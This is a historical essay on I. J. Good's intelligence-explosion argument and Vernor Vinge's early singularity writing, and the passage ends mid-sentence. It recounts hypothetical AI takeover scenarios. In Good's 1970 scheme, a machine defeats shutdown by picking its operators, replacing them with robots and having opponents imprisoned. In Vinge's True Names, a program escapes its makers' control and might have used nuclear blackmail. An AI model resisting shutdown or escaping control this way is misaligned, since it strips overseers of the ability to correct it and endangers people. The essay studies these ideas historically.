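# Vernor Vinge and I. J. Good's intelligence explosion argument, 1983 to 1993

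## Who Good and Vinge were, and what is in dispute

The intelligence explosion argument starts from the premise that people build a machine better than they are at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, until human intelligence was far behind. The British statistician I. J. Good named this process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge published a similar idea in 1983 without mentioning Good. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge quoted Good at length and drew a darker conclusion. Good had opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, whereas Vinge opened by forecasting that people would have the means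 to do so within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

Reference works disagree about whether to credit Good or Vinge with the idea of the technological singularity. History of Information, an online chronology, credits Good in an entry titled *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), an obituary in the science fiction trade magazine Locus, credits Vinge with introducing it. Both could be right if Good supplied the mechanism and Vinge the name, but this assumes that the two men were describing the same thing.

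### The idea and its terms

A lens grinder with poor eyesight who makes herself a pair of glasses can then see well enough to grind a more accurate pair, and with that pair she can grind a better one still. Similarly, a machine that designs machines could design one that is better at design, which could then design a better one still. But once the lens grinder's glasses correct her sight completely, another pair won't help. Much of the dispute over the intelligence explosion argument is about whether intelligence has a similar limit, and how far above the human level it might lie.

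Good called the machine that starts the process an *ultraintelligent machine*. In the passage that Vinge later quoted, Good defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any person, however clever. The word "all" matters because it includes machine design, so an ultraintelligent machine must be better than people at designing machines. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, since it may be useless at designing chess programs. Good used the term *intelligence explosion* for what happens next, when ultraintelligent machines design better machines, which design better ones again.

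Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". History of Information and the University of St Andrews' MacTutor biography, *Irving John Good*, both quote the passage but stop just before this *docility clause*, so a reader who knows Good only from them will take him for a simple optimist.

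The *Singularity* is Vinge's name for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and for the break in human history that he expected to follow. It could begin with a machine of Good's kind, but Vinge thought that large computer networks might also "wake up", that people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or that biologists might improve the human brain directly. In each case he expected a *runaway*, in which each advance in intelligence makes the next one come sooner.

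### I. J. Good

Irving John Good (1916–2009) grew up in London and took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941. On 27 May 1941, according to The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good*, he worked his first shift in Hut 8 at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where Alan Turing led the attack on German naval ciphers. Good was the main statistician under Turing and then under two later chiefs. According to his curriculum vitae, Virginia Tech's *Good, Irving John* (2004), in 1943 he helped to specify the second version of Colossus, an early electronic computer for codebreaking, and he produced more than half of the theory for using the machines.

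In an interview that MacTutor quotes, Good recalled playing chess and Go with Turing off shift and discussing whether machines could be intelligent. Turing wrote in 1951 that once machines could think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about the dangers of AI, dates Good's first description of an intelligence explosion to 1959, eight years after Turing's remark. Good had just spent a few weeks as a consultant to IBM, where his work included evaluating the perceptron, an early machine that learned to sort patterns. By the time of his 1965 paper, he had worked with computers for over twenty years and had been thinking about an intelligence explosion for at least six.

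Good worked mainly in statistics, where he belonged to the Bayesian school, then out of favour. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person starts with and revises as evidence comes in. Gizmodo reports that Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability, because no evidence can shift a belief that starts at zero. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) counts him among the founders of modern Bayesian inference. When Good wrote that the arrival of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century was "more probable than not", he was using the vocabulary of his profession to state a degree of belief above one half.

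After the war Good taught at Manchester for three years, then worked for British signals intelligence until 1959 and for the Admiralty until 1962. He wrote most of his famous paper before he went to Oxford, though people usually connect it with Oxford because it appeared while he held a fellowship at Trinity College and the nearby Atlas Computer Laboratory, from 1964 to 1967. According to a note to the paper, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, it grew out of talks he gave at a conference on biological communication in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963. He finished the first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. He also thanks a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research body where he was a consultant from 1962 to 1964, according to his curriculum vitae.

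In July 1967 Good moved to what is now Virginia Tech, where he stayed until he retired in 1994. Also in 1967, he briefly advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the film with the murderous computer HAL.

### Where the paper appeared

Good's paper takes up pages 31 to 88 of the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, a technical series that Academic Press started in 1960. People tend to describe the series as an annual, and six volumes by 1965 comes to about one a year, but an Australian library record, CAVAL's *Advances in computers*, lists its frequency as "Irregular". Each volume collects a handful of long articles. The publisher's page for *Advances in Computers* says they treat their subjects in greater depth and breadth than journals usually allow, which would explain why Good's paper could run to 58 pages.

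Good's article appeared in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers* (1966). The table of contents at dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists it between an article on information retrieval and one on digital training devices. Later articles cover computer arithmetic, the merits of people and machines for exploring space, and the handling of data from particle detectors. In the publisher's description of the volume, the editors, Franz Alt and Morris Rubinoff, call the use of computers in areas "akin to human thinking" one of the most active frontiers of the time. They name information retrieval and ultraintelligent machines as two such areas covered in the volume.

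The likely readers were computer specialists with access to a good technical library. The publisher still quotes *CHOICE*, a review magazine for librarians, recommending the series as "mandatory for academic libraries supporting computer science departments". The quote is undated, and few universities had such a department in 1965. So the paper appeared in a respectable series and was probably in many libraries, but the general public had no reason to open the book.

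### Vernor Vinge

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was 28 years younger than Good and came from Waukesha, Wisconsin. He earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, in 1971 and taught at San Diego State University from 1972 to 2000. He taught both mathematics and computer science. Obituaries call him a professor of mathematics, and he gave the Department of Mathematical Sciences as his address in 1993, but the university lists him as an emeritus professor of computer science.

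Vinge was a published writer before he became a professor. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* gives his first story as "Apartness", which appeared in the British magazine *New Worlds* in June 1965, the year of Good's paper, when Vinge was twenty. He made his name with *True Names* (1981), a novella about hackers who meet in a shared virtual world. Most of his work is "hard" science fiction, which tries to extrapolate from real science and engineering. A writer who does this honestly has to decide what happens after someone builds a superhuman intelligence, so Vinge had a practical reason to care about the subject. His novels won three Hugo Awards, science fiction's best-known prize. He left teaching in 2000 to write full-time and died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024.

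### Von Neumann's "singularity"

Others applied the word "singularity" to human history before Vinge did. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving in an orderly way. For example, 1/*x* has no value at *x* = 0 and grows without bound as *x* approaches 0. The historical use goes back at least to John von Neumann, a mathematician who did founding work on game theory and electronic computing, or to his friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician. In the memorial article *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

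Ulam's account is a single sentence in a page of personal reminiscences. He puts von Neumann's previous remark in quotation marks but not this sentence, so the word "singularity" may be Ulam's own.

Vinge accepted it as von Neumann's, but it seemed to Vinge that von Neumann was still thinking of "normal progress", while he himself saw superhuman minds as the essence of the matter. Without them, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. In a 2001 interview, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes, he agreed with von Neumann that the future becomes unknowable but disagreed about the reason. He took von Neumann's reason to be that the technology becomes too advanced, whereas his own was that technology creates something smarter than people, after which people no longer do the inventing.

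This is a fair reading of Ulam's sentence, since nothing in it concerns machine minds. But the sentence is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed. Ulam also records that von Neumann spent part of his last years on an unfinished theory of automata and was closely interested in the nervous system, so he may well have thought about intelligent machines even if they did not come up in this conversation.

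### Chronology

- **1965.** Good's paper appears in *Advances in Computers*.
- **1966.** The American magazine *Analog* prints Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!" in March. Vinge later listed it among the works through which awareness of superhuman intelligence spread.
- **1982.** Vinge first uses the phrase "technological singularity", on a scientific panel. The date rests on his own memory in the 2001 interview.
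- **1983.** *Omni*, a popular science magazine, prints a short opinion piece by Vinge in January. On his web page, Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, calls it "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction has no earlier printed example of the word in this sense.
- **1986.** Vinge publishes *Marooned in Realtime*, a murder mystery on an Earth that the rest of humanity has left behind.
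- **1992.** Vinge publishes *A Fire Upon the Deep*, set in a galaxy whose regions, the Zones of Thought, limit how intelligent minds and machines can become.
- **1993.** Vinge presents his paper at the VISION-21 Symposium in Ohio on 30–31 March. *Whole Earth Review* prints a slightly changed version that winter.

### The disputed questions

In September 1998 Vinge and his critics argued about the Singularity for two weeks on a public mailing list. The economist Robin Hanson had already collected a set of invited comments, and his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists Good, by then in his eighties, among the invitees. Some later disagreements are about history, and others are about whether the argument is sound.

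- Had readers forgotten Good's paper by the time Vinge quoted it in 1993?
- Did Vinge draw on Good for the idea he published in 1983, or did he reach it himself?
- Did Vinge's 1993 paper bring Good back to readers, or would they have found him anyway?
- Is the Singularity the same claim as the intelligence explosion, or did Vinge add to it?
- Can people control a machine that is far more intelligent than they are?
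- Does each gain in intelligence bring the next one sooner, or do the gains get harder to find?

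## Good in 1965: the last invention, if the machine is docile

Good made his argument in three sentences of a 58-page paper. Most of the other pages develop a theory of how groups of brain cells represent meaning, because Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thought its designers would need to know more about the brain or about human thought. The three sentences don't depend on that theory. flyingpenguin reprints them in full, and they break down into five steps:

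1. An ultraintelligent machine can, by definition, "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines "is one of these intellectual activities".
3. So an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines".
4. Then there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence "far behind".
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

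Few people would dispute the definition, or deny that designing a machine takes intelligence. The third step is less obvious than it looks, because Good doesn't say what the new machines are better *than*. The definition only guarantees that an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person could. But people designed the ultraintelligent machine, and it is presumably the best machine they have built. Since it is a far better designer than they are, it ought to be able to improve on their best work, and so design a machine better than itself.

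Good's argument still has a gap, because he compares the machine with any one person, but it takes a team to design a computer. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still be worse at design than a company that employs a thousand of them. Good could reply that people who can build one such machine can build a thousand, and he did expect there to be large numbers of these machines.

### What the argument takes for granted

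Good had already made the argument in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), which was based on a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. He supposed that people had designed a good enough machine, perhaps at a cost of $100 million. They could then use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would have to work any more.

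In the 1959 version, people put the machine to work. The 1965 passage moves from what the machine *could* design to what *would* happen, without mentioning anyone's decision to let it. But a docile machine would presumably design its successor only if someone asked it to. If the machine is docile, then, people could delay or refuse the explosion, so Good also needs the premise that someone will agree to it.

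Good also assumes that each improvement makes another one possible, and that the improvements don't shrink too fast. If every machine could design a better one, but each gain was half the size of the one before, the machines would keep improving forever, yet the total gain would never exceed twice the first. There would be no explosion, even though every machine in the series "could design even better machines". Von Neumann had described a similar process in a 1949 lecture that Muehlhauser quotes. He thought that automata below a "critical size" can only produce automata simpler than themselves, while above it the process "can become explosive". Good's 1965 passage mentions no such threshold and assumes that a machine just above the human level is already capable of starting self-sustaining improvement.

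Good also says nothing about time. A better design still has to be built, tested and paid for, and a cleverer designer can speed up only some of this. The explosion can be fast only if nothing outside the machine's mind holds it back for long. Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, begins an analysis of the intelligence explosion with Good's paragraph, under the heading "Growth Rates of Cognitive Reinvestment". Under that heading, Good's fourth step becomes a question of how much more intelligence a machine gains from the intelligence it uses to improve itself. Good's word "unquestionably" excludes the possibility that the gain is disappointing.

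In 1959 Good had at least given a reason to expect a sudden change. He thought a mechanical brain would not be much use until it was near a "critical size", so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having "a great many exceedingly good ones". He regarded this speed as a problem, and he thought research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially important because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

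Good was a statistician who would not give even the existence of God a probability of zero, so "unquestionably" was a strong word for him to use. His doubts were about an earlier stage, the building of the first machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat quotes Good's reply in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. He took Bowden's remark as a sign that very intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion.

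Good therefore thought the gap between matching people and far surpassing them was small. In 1959 he had argued that within ten years electronic parts might be a million times as fast as brain cells, and that engineers could select good designs intelligently, whereas evolution is "wasteful and blind". He weighed against this the huge number of neurons in the human cortex, though he noted that a chimpanzee has almost as many. By 1965 he no longer thought speed would be enough. In a passage on organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he said the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", doing a vast number of things at once, as a brain does.

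### The docility clause

Good's condition that the machine be docile applies only to the claim about the last invention. A machine that isn't docile could still design better machines, so the explosion would happen anyway. People would then need to invent at least one more thing, a means of control, while competing against something much cleverer than they are.

Good's condition is odd because it relies on the machine to tell people how to control it, rather than requiring them to know before they switch it on. As Barrat points out, this implies that they won't know how to do it themselves. So they have to trust the machine's answer before they have secure control over it.

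Good's argument avoids circularity because people don't need full control of the machine to get its advice. At the start they need only a machine that is willing to answer one question honestly, and they could use the answer to turn its perhaps temporary good behaviour into more lasting control. A business owner does much the same thing by asking a trusted accountant to design the checks on the company's books. If the accountant is honest, the checks will be good, and they will still work if he is tempted later. If he is already stealing, he will leave himself a loophole, and the owner, who knows less about accounts, may never find it.

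Good's plan is therefore not circular, but it is risky because people can't tell honest advice from dishonest advice. People can sometimes check an answer they could never have found. For example, it is hard to split a very large number into its prime factors, but anyone with the factors can multiply them together. If a method of control were as easy to check, the machine's honesty would hardly matter. But a flaw in the method may show only when the machine exploits it, and by then it is too late to ask for a better one.

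The condition also covers only the first ultraintelligent machine, and in the explosion later machines would soon replace it. Good accepted in his opening paragraph that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" So the first machine would have to make its successors docile too, or explain to people how to control machines whose workings they couldn't guess.

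Somebody has to make the first machine docile, and Good's 1959 paper is clearer about this than the famous passage. He wrote there that the explosion might lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". People have to do this before the machine can advise them, and it may be harder than it sounds. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), which Muehlhauser includes in his timeline, robots are ordered to serve and obey people and to guard them from harm. They carry out the orders by interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising anyone who resists.

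Right after the docility clause, Good called it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", and added that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". By "this point" he may have meant the explosion, the need for control, or both. He did cite three works, numbers 22, 34 and 44 in his reference list, for the claim that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. One is probably his own 1959 paper. Another may be "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence", a chapter he wrote for *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), which he also edited. If so, he was largely citing himself, as one would expect if hardly anyone else outside fiction was making the point.

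Five years later, Good (1970) discussed the dangers at more length in *Some future social repercussions of computers*. He expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he also explained why they couldn't rely on switching off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs and advising that they be paid well. Later it could replace the operators with robots and have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and eventually imprisoned or executed.

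In this takeover, Good now described how people could lose control by following the machine's advice, which he had hoped in 1965 would teach them how to keep control. His remedy was to watch the machines' "motivation" closely, as people should with politicians. That is sensible, but it requires people to judge the motives of something much cleverer than themselves.

Even so, he didn't give up the idea of asking the machine. In a passage that Muehlhauser dates to 1982, and that probably comes from an earlier printing of Good's *Ethical machines* (1986), he complained that philosophers were nowhere near solving their problems after 2,500 years. He wondered whether people had to wait for the solutions before they could design an ethical machine. He thought it "cannot be ruled out" that they could build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the problems. As before, the weakness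 is that people would be taking moral instruction from a machine they had built without knowing how to make it moral.

### Why Good wanted the machine early

Good's paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The next sentence is about the brain, and Good does not explain in the opening paragraph why survival would depend on such a machine.

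We have to look elsewhere for his reasons. In a later passage that Barrat quotes, Good wrote that the machines would cause social problems but might also solve them, together with the problems "created by microbes and men". He expected people to fear and respect such machines, "and perhaps even" to love them. The matter seemed to him "very real and urgent". He had been more specific in his 1962 chapter, where he wrote that the machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, and would have to, to make up for the trouble they caused. They would cause overpopulation by getting rid of disease, and the simpler robots they designed would put people out of work.

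These are reasons to want the machine, but they don't show that humanity will die out without it, or that it has to come early. To show that, Good needs a disaster that is likely to happen first. The obvious candidate is nuclear war, and there is some evidence that he had it in mind. In 1998 he said he had written his opening sentence "during the Cold War", and one proposal in his 1970 paper is a scheme for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation.

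The timing fits this too, since Good gave the first of the talks that led to the paper in the month of the Cuban missile crisis. Barrat mentions the crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy among the events that may have influenced Good. But Kennedy died in November 1963, seven months after Good finished his first draft, so the assassination could have affected only the light revision that followed.

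Barrat also suggests that Good's war work led him to expect rescue from machines, since computers at Bletchley Park had already helped to save Britain. This is plausible, but Barrat presents it as his own inference and concedes that the codebreaking did not lead directly to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

Good thought that people would probably build the machine fairly soon. In 1959 he had guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that people would succeed within a century, which he thought likely. In 1965 he was more cautious about the date. He considered it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built "within the twentieth century" and that it would be "the last invention that man need make", because it would set off an intelligence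 explosion. He added that this would "transform society in an unimaginable way".

This forecast omits the docility clause. Read literally, it means Good thought it more likely than not that people would build the machine and it would then be the last invention they needed. By his own argument, it can be the last only if it is docile, so he must also have thought that an ultraintelligent machine, once built, would more likely than not be docile. But he may have left the clause out just to keep the sentence short. The copy of the famous passage on organism.earth also omits the clause and puts a full stop in its place.

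### From "survival" to "extinction"

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote but nobody read out at the ceremony. Barrat later got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and close friend for about thirty years, who remembered that he had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. Writing in the third person, Good quoted the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

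The evidence for this change of mind is a single unpublished document, and Barrat, who found it, was writing a book about the dangers of AI. But he quotes Good's words directly, and they agree with what Pendleton had already told him. The wording is also fairly mild, since Good only "suspects" that he had it the wrong way round.

The biography doesn't retract the argument for an explosion. It adds the missing premise that somebody will choose to build the machine, because a country that holds back has to worry that its rivals won't. But Good was no longer confident that the machine would save people. A country in a race has little time to make sure that its machine is docile, though Good didn't spell this out.

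Good had also considered human extinction before. He mentioned extermination in 1959, and in 1970 he considered a world in which machines had replaced people entirely. He reasoned that such a world would have zero value if the machines weren't conscious. He thought this better than many human societies, whose total value he put below zero because a few people had lived in luxury and most in misery.

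The biography also repeats a sentence from the opening paragraph of the 1965 paper, "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". Ancient dramatists used a crane to lower a *deus ex machina*, a god, onto the stage to rescue the characters. In 1965 the sentence came soon after Good's guess about neural circuitry, and he mainly meant a likeness to the brain. In the 1998 biography it comes straight after the remark about lemmings.

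## Vinge up to 1986: a future that writers cannot describe

In 1965 Good thought it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. Vinge had already written a science fiction story about using a machine to raise intelligence. He was in his last year of high school in 1962, the year Good gave the first of the talks behind his paper. Over the next two decades, Vinge kept running into the problem that a novelist has to imagine the society an ultraintelligent machine would create. Good never faced this problem because he could write that the machine would transform society in an unimaginable way without having to describe the result.

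### "Bookworm, Run!"

Vinge's introductory note to the story, in Barnes & Noble's *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, describes how he came to write it. As a boy he wanted interstellar empires, supercomputers and effective immortality. He reasoned that technology ultimately depends on intelligence, and wondered what would happen if people used technology to increase intelligence or create it. This is the beginning of a feedback loop, but his sentence trails off before he describes the whole loop. He wrote the note long after 1962, so he may have remembered his teenage thoughts as tidier than they were.

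For the story he chose *intelligence amplification* (IA), which means raising a person's intelligence with computers instead of building a separate artificial mind. He thought of memory as information retrieval, which computers could already do, and saw no reason why hardware couldn't help with reasoning too. He planned to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer, and thought he might be the first author to do so. He was wrong, because cyborgs had been common in science fiction for almost four decades, according to Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), though writers had mostly used them to explore stronger bodies or doubts about identity.

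In the planned story, scientists would try the link on chimpanzees first. Vinge told the plot to his younger sister, who said it sounded pretty dull except for the part about the chimpanzee. So he wrote about the chimpanzee and put off "the important story, the one with a human hero" until the first story had made him famous.

The chimpanzee is Norman Simmons, whom surgeons have given roughly human intelligence and whose brain has a wireless link to a computer database. By mistake he gets access to Files Central, which holds all the information the US government has, secret or not. The Library of Congress takes up barely a tenth of it. Norman asks for everything, and then learns from his new memories that he has committed a serious crime. He escapes from an underground military complex, identifies the local Soviet spies from scattered facts, and goes to them hoping to reach Canada. The army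 catches them all, and the Soviets turn out to have been doing similar experiments on a dog.

Norman gains an enormous memory, but he doesn't become much better at thinking. When he needs a password, he gets a secret report on the mathematics of passwords, and the amount of detail makes him scream. He can recall the flying instructions for a light aircraft, yet he climbs too steeply on take-off and stalls it. Only his detection of the spies suggests that he can do more than look things up.

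In the story, Norman makes one big jump in knowledge and then stops, because Files Central is large but finite, and nothing he learns leads him to build a better link. The critic at The Alexandrian, a website, is therefore too generous in reading the story as an early version of the Singularity, with "essentially infinite growth in personal knowledge". Vinge himself told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 only that the ending mentions some of the consequences of such a change, without using the word "singularity".

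### The story Campbell turned down

John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, bought "Bookworm, Run!" and printed it in 1966. According to Vinge, he later tried to sell Campbell a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and Campbell rejected it with the words "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." This well-known anecdote comes from comments Vinge made after Campbell died in 1971. It isn't in the note that introduces "Bookworm, Run!", which ends with Campbell buying the chimpanzee version.

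The blogger James Wallace Harris calls the reasoning behind the rejection silly in *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025). He points out that science fiction writers described space travel long before anyone went into space, and that Campbell had already published *Slan*, A. E. van Vogt's novel about a superhuman race, and many similar stories. Harris thinks a writer can work from what a superhuman perceives and does without knowing what it feels like to be one.

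Campbell's rejection is surprising given his record, since Vinge names Campbell's own stories in *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview with Reason, among those that pointed him towards the Singularity. But the comparison with space travel is weak. A writer can describe a rocket without matching its speed, but to show a character making a brilliant plan, he has to think of the plan himself. He can spend a month on what the character works out in a second, but that only produces a character who thinks quickly. Harris also mentions Charlie Gordon, the hero of Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, whom an operation turns into a genius. By Harris's own account, Charlie reaches the top of the human range but doesn't go beyond it.

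Vinge had avoided this problem by writing about a chimpanzee. A chimpanzee whose intelligence is greatly increased ends up at about the reader's level, so a human author can write its thoughts. A human being who gained as much would have a level of intelligence the author had never experienced.

### "True Names"

Vinge finally wrote about amplified people in *True Names* (1981), which he finished in January 1980. Its hero, Roger Pollack, is a novelist who belongs to a circle of hackers under the name Mr. Slippery. Federal agents find out who he is and force him to hunt for the Mailman, an unknown figure who has been secretly changing the programs the government uses to allocate resources and interpret its laws. The agents can check only the older departments, where about thirty per cent of the programs have been tampered with. The Mailman never talks to anyone in real time and usually takes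 a day or two to reply.

To defeat the Mailman's defences, Pollack and another hacker, Erythrina, take over almost all the world's connected computing power, and their minds expand to fill it. Pollack sees the Earth through millions of sensors and keeps track of every ship, aircraft and loan. Vinge can describe this because it mostly consists of perceiving and controlling more. Then they have to decide whether to rule the world, and they reason much as any decent people might. They would have to destroy at least four major cities and set up a secret police, and they would end up worse than the government, so they give up their power.

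Back at his ordinary size, Pollack can't understand what he had been. He compares himself to a fish trying to imagine how a man in a plane might feel. This neatly avoids Campbell's objection, because Vinge can tell the reader that Pollack once understood things that humans can't, but doesn't have to say what they were, since Pollack remembers them poorly.

The Mailman turns out to be a program. About ten years earlier, a team at the National Security Agency had tried to automate the protection of computer systems by writing a small core program that would live inside large systems and gradually grow in power and awareness, whatever its operators did. Their managers feared a Frankenstein's monster, or at least feared for their own positions, and cancelled the project, but somebody left a copy behind. The Mailman answers slowly because it needs hours of processing for a few seconds of self-awareness.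 It had been conscious in a human way for only fifteen or twenty hours in total when Pollack and Erythrina destroyed it.

The Mailman grows by spreading through the networks as they get faster, whereas Good's ultraintelligent machine would grow by designing better machines. Its makers wanted it to protect the system, and it escapes their control because it protects the system against everyone, including the owners. This bears directly on Good's hope of giving machines the right aim. Erythrina suspects that the Mailman would eventually have used nuclear blackmail to make the rest of the world obey.

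Erythrina is really Debby Charteris, an old woman who has had one stroke and expects more. She has adapted the Mailman's core program to take on her own personality, and every time she connects to the network she transfers a little more of herself to it. After her body dies, she will live on as a program. She tells Pollack that she will be slow like the Mailman, "at least till I design faster processors". Vinge comes close to Good's mechanism here, since a mind that is already more than human plans to improve the hardware it runs on, but he doesn't develop the idea further.

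Pollack could probably still stop her, but decides not to. He reflects that every race must reach a point where its slavery or greatness depends on the goodwill of one or two persons, and he is thankful that the person is Erythrina and not the Mailman. Good had asked for a machine docile enough to explain how to control it, but Pollack has no means of control and relies on his good opinion of a friend. The story breaks off as he glimpses a time when everyone will have such power, with millennia to follow.

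Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, stated the danger more generally in an afterword to the 1984 edition. He thought the "ultimate risk" would come when people designed programs to make themselves more and more powerful through learning and "self-evolution". A slight accident of careless design could then be enough for the machines to put their own goals ahead of ours. Minsky also warned that people don't know their own wishes as well as they suppose, and that any servant free to choose its methods may misinterpret those wishes. His self-enhancing programs are closer to Good's machines than the Mailman is.

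### The panel at AAAI-82

None of these stories named the change they led up to. Vinge told Blaschke that he first used "singularity" in this sense on a panel at AAAI-82, the 1982 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He named the same conference in the *Reason* interview. If his memory is right, he used the word in front of AI researchers before he used it in print.

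In a recollection quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said it occurred to him on the panel that if people ever made an intelligence equivalent to a human one, things would "very soon" be very different. Good's explosion starts with a machine that far surpasses everyone, but Vinge started with one that is only as good as a person, so he needed a further reason to expect great changes soon afterwards. Good had offered one in his guess that an ultraintelligent machine would cost only twice as much as a human-level one. Vinge didn't give a reason in this short recollection.

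### The *Omni* essay

The word first appeared in print in a short essay by Vinge, on page 10 of the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. The issue had 132 pages, according to Author Wars' bibliographic listing, *Omni, January 1983*. Vinge remembered the essay as about 900 words, or roughly a page of a large magazine. It ran in "First Word", a column that different people wrote from month to month. Author Wars credits the April column to Minsky. Socrates (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, reproduces a scan of Vinge's page.

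The central passage, which the Historical Dictionary reprints, begins "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." When this happens, Vinge writes, human history will have reached "a kind of singularity". He compares this impenetrable transition to the "knotted" space-time in the middle of a black hole, and predicts that the world will then pass far beyond our understanding.

In Einstein's theory of gravity, the matter at the centre of a black hole is crushed to infinite density, and the equations stop giving usable answers. No signal from there can reach anyone outside. The comparison suggests that people living before the event can't see past it and that their theories of how the world works won't hold afterwards. Later critics disputed this unknowability claim. Vinge's image is about how much people can know, while Good's word "explosion" is about how fast intelligence grows,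 and either could be true without the other.

In the rest of the passage, Vinge writes that the singularity already "haunts" a number of science fiction writers because it makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. Starships would probably take a long time to develop, and as The Alexandrian's critic explains, Vinge thinks people would have turned into something else well before they had any. A writer who wants human beings to rule an interstellar empire has to explain why nobody made a superhuman mind first. Vinge told Blaschke that he found this sad, since he liked large-scale stories and neither he nor his readers were post-human.

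In the essay, Vinge says that a writer who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. The war would set technology back, prevent an ultraintelligent machine, and leave people as they are. Good, by contrast, had probably wanted such a machine partly because he feared a nuclear war.

The century is also the closest the passage comes to a date. "Soon" is vague, but Vinge thought that even a story set a hundred years ahead would need a war to keep it intelligible, so he must have expected greater intelligences before about 2083. He gave no year or probability, whereas Good had given both.

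The passage doesn't name Good or contain his argument. In it, Vinge doesn't explain how people will create the greater intelligences or whether they will be machines. He also doesn't say that they will design better ones. Vinge doesn't need a chain of improvements, because a single success is enough to bring on the singularity.

Vinge doesn't discuss control in the passage, or whether the new world will be good or bad for people. He had thought about control, since "True Names" is largely about a program that nobody controls. But neither question makes much difference to the problem he was describing, because a writer would find a docile superhuman mind just as hard to portray as a hostile one.

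### The Peace War and Marooned in Realtime

In *The Peace War* (1984), Vinge used a political version of his nuclear war. A central authority clings to power by suppressing technology, so progress slows and the characters stay human. When *Reason*'s interviewer asked whether the Singularity had influenced the book, Vinge replied that it was there, "but far offstage". The novel introduced the "bobble", an impenetrable force field that stops time inside it, so a person in a bobble comes out in the future without having aged or noticed time passing.

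In the sequel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), he used bobbles to get his characters past the Singularity without showing it to them. They have gone into stasis for various reasons and, according to the blog Ramshackle Vampire (2012), all come out some time after 2250 to find the Earth's cities abandoned. The few survivors keep travelling forward in stasis until every trace of civilisation has worn away. A detective among them has to solve a murder, while the much larger question of what happened to everyone else stays in the background. *Murder in deep time* (2009), a review, describes that mystery as literally geological ages old.

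The survivors argue about it throughout the book, and they have several explanations to choose from:

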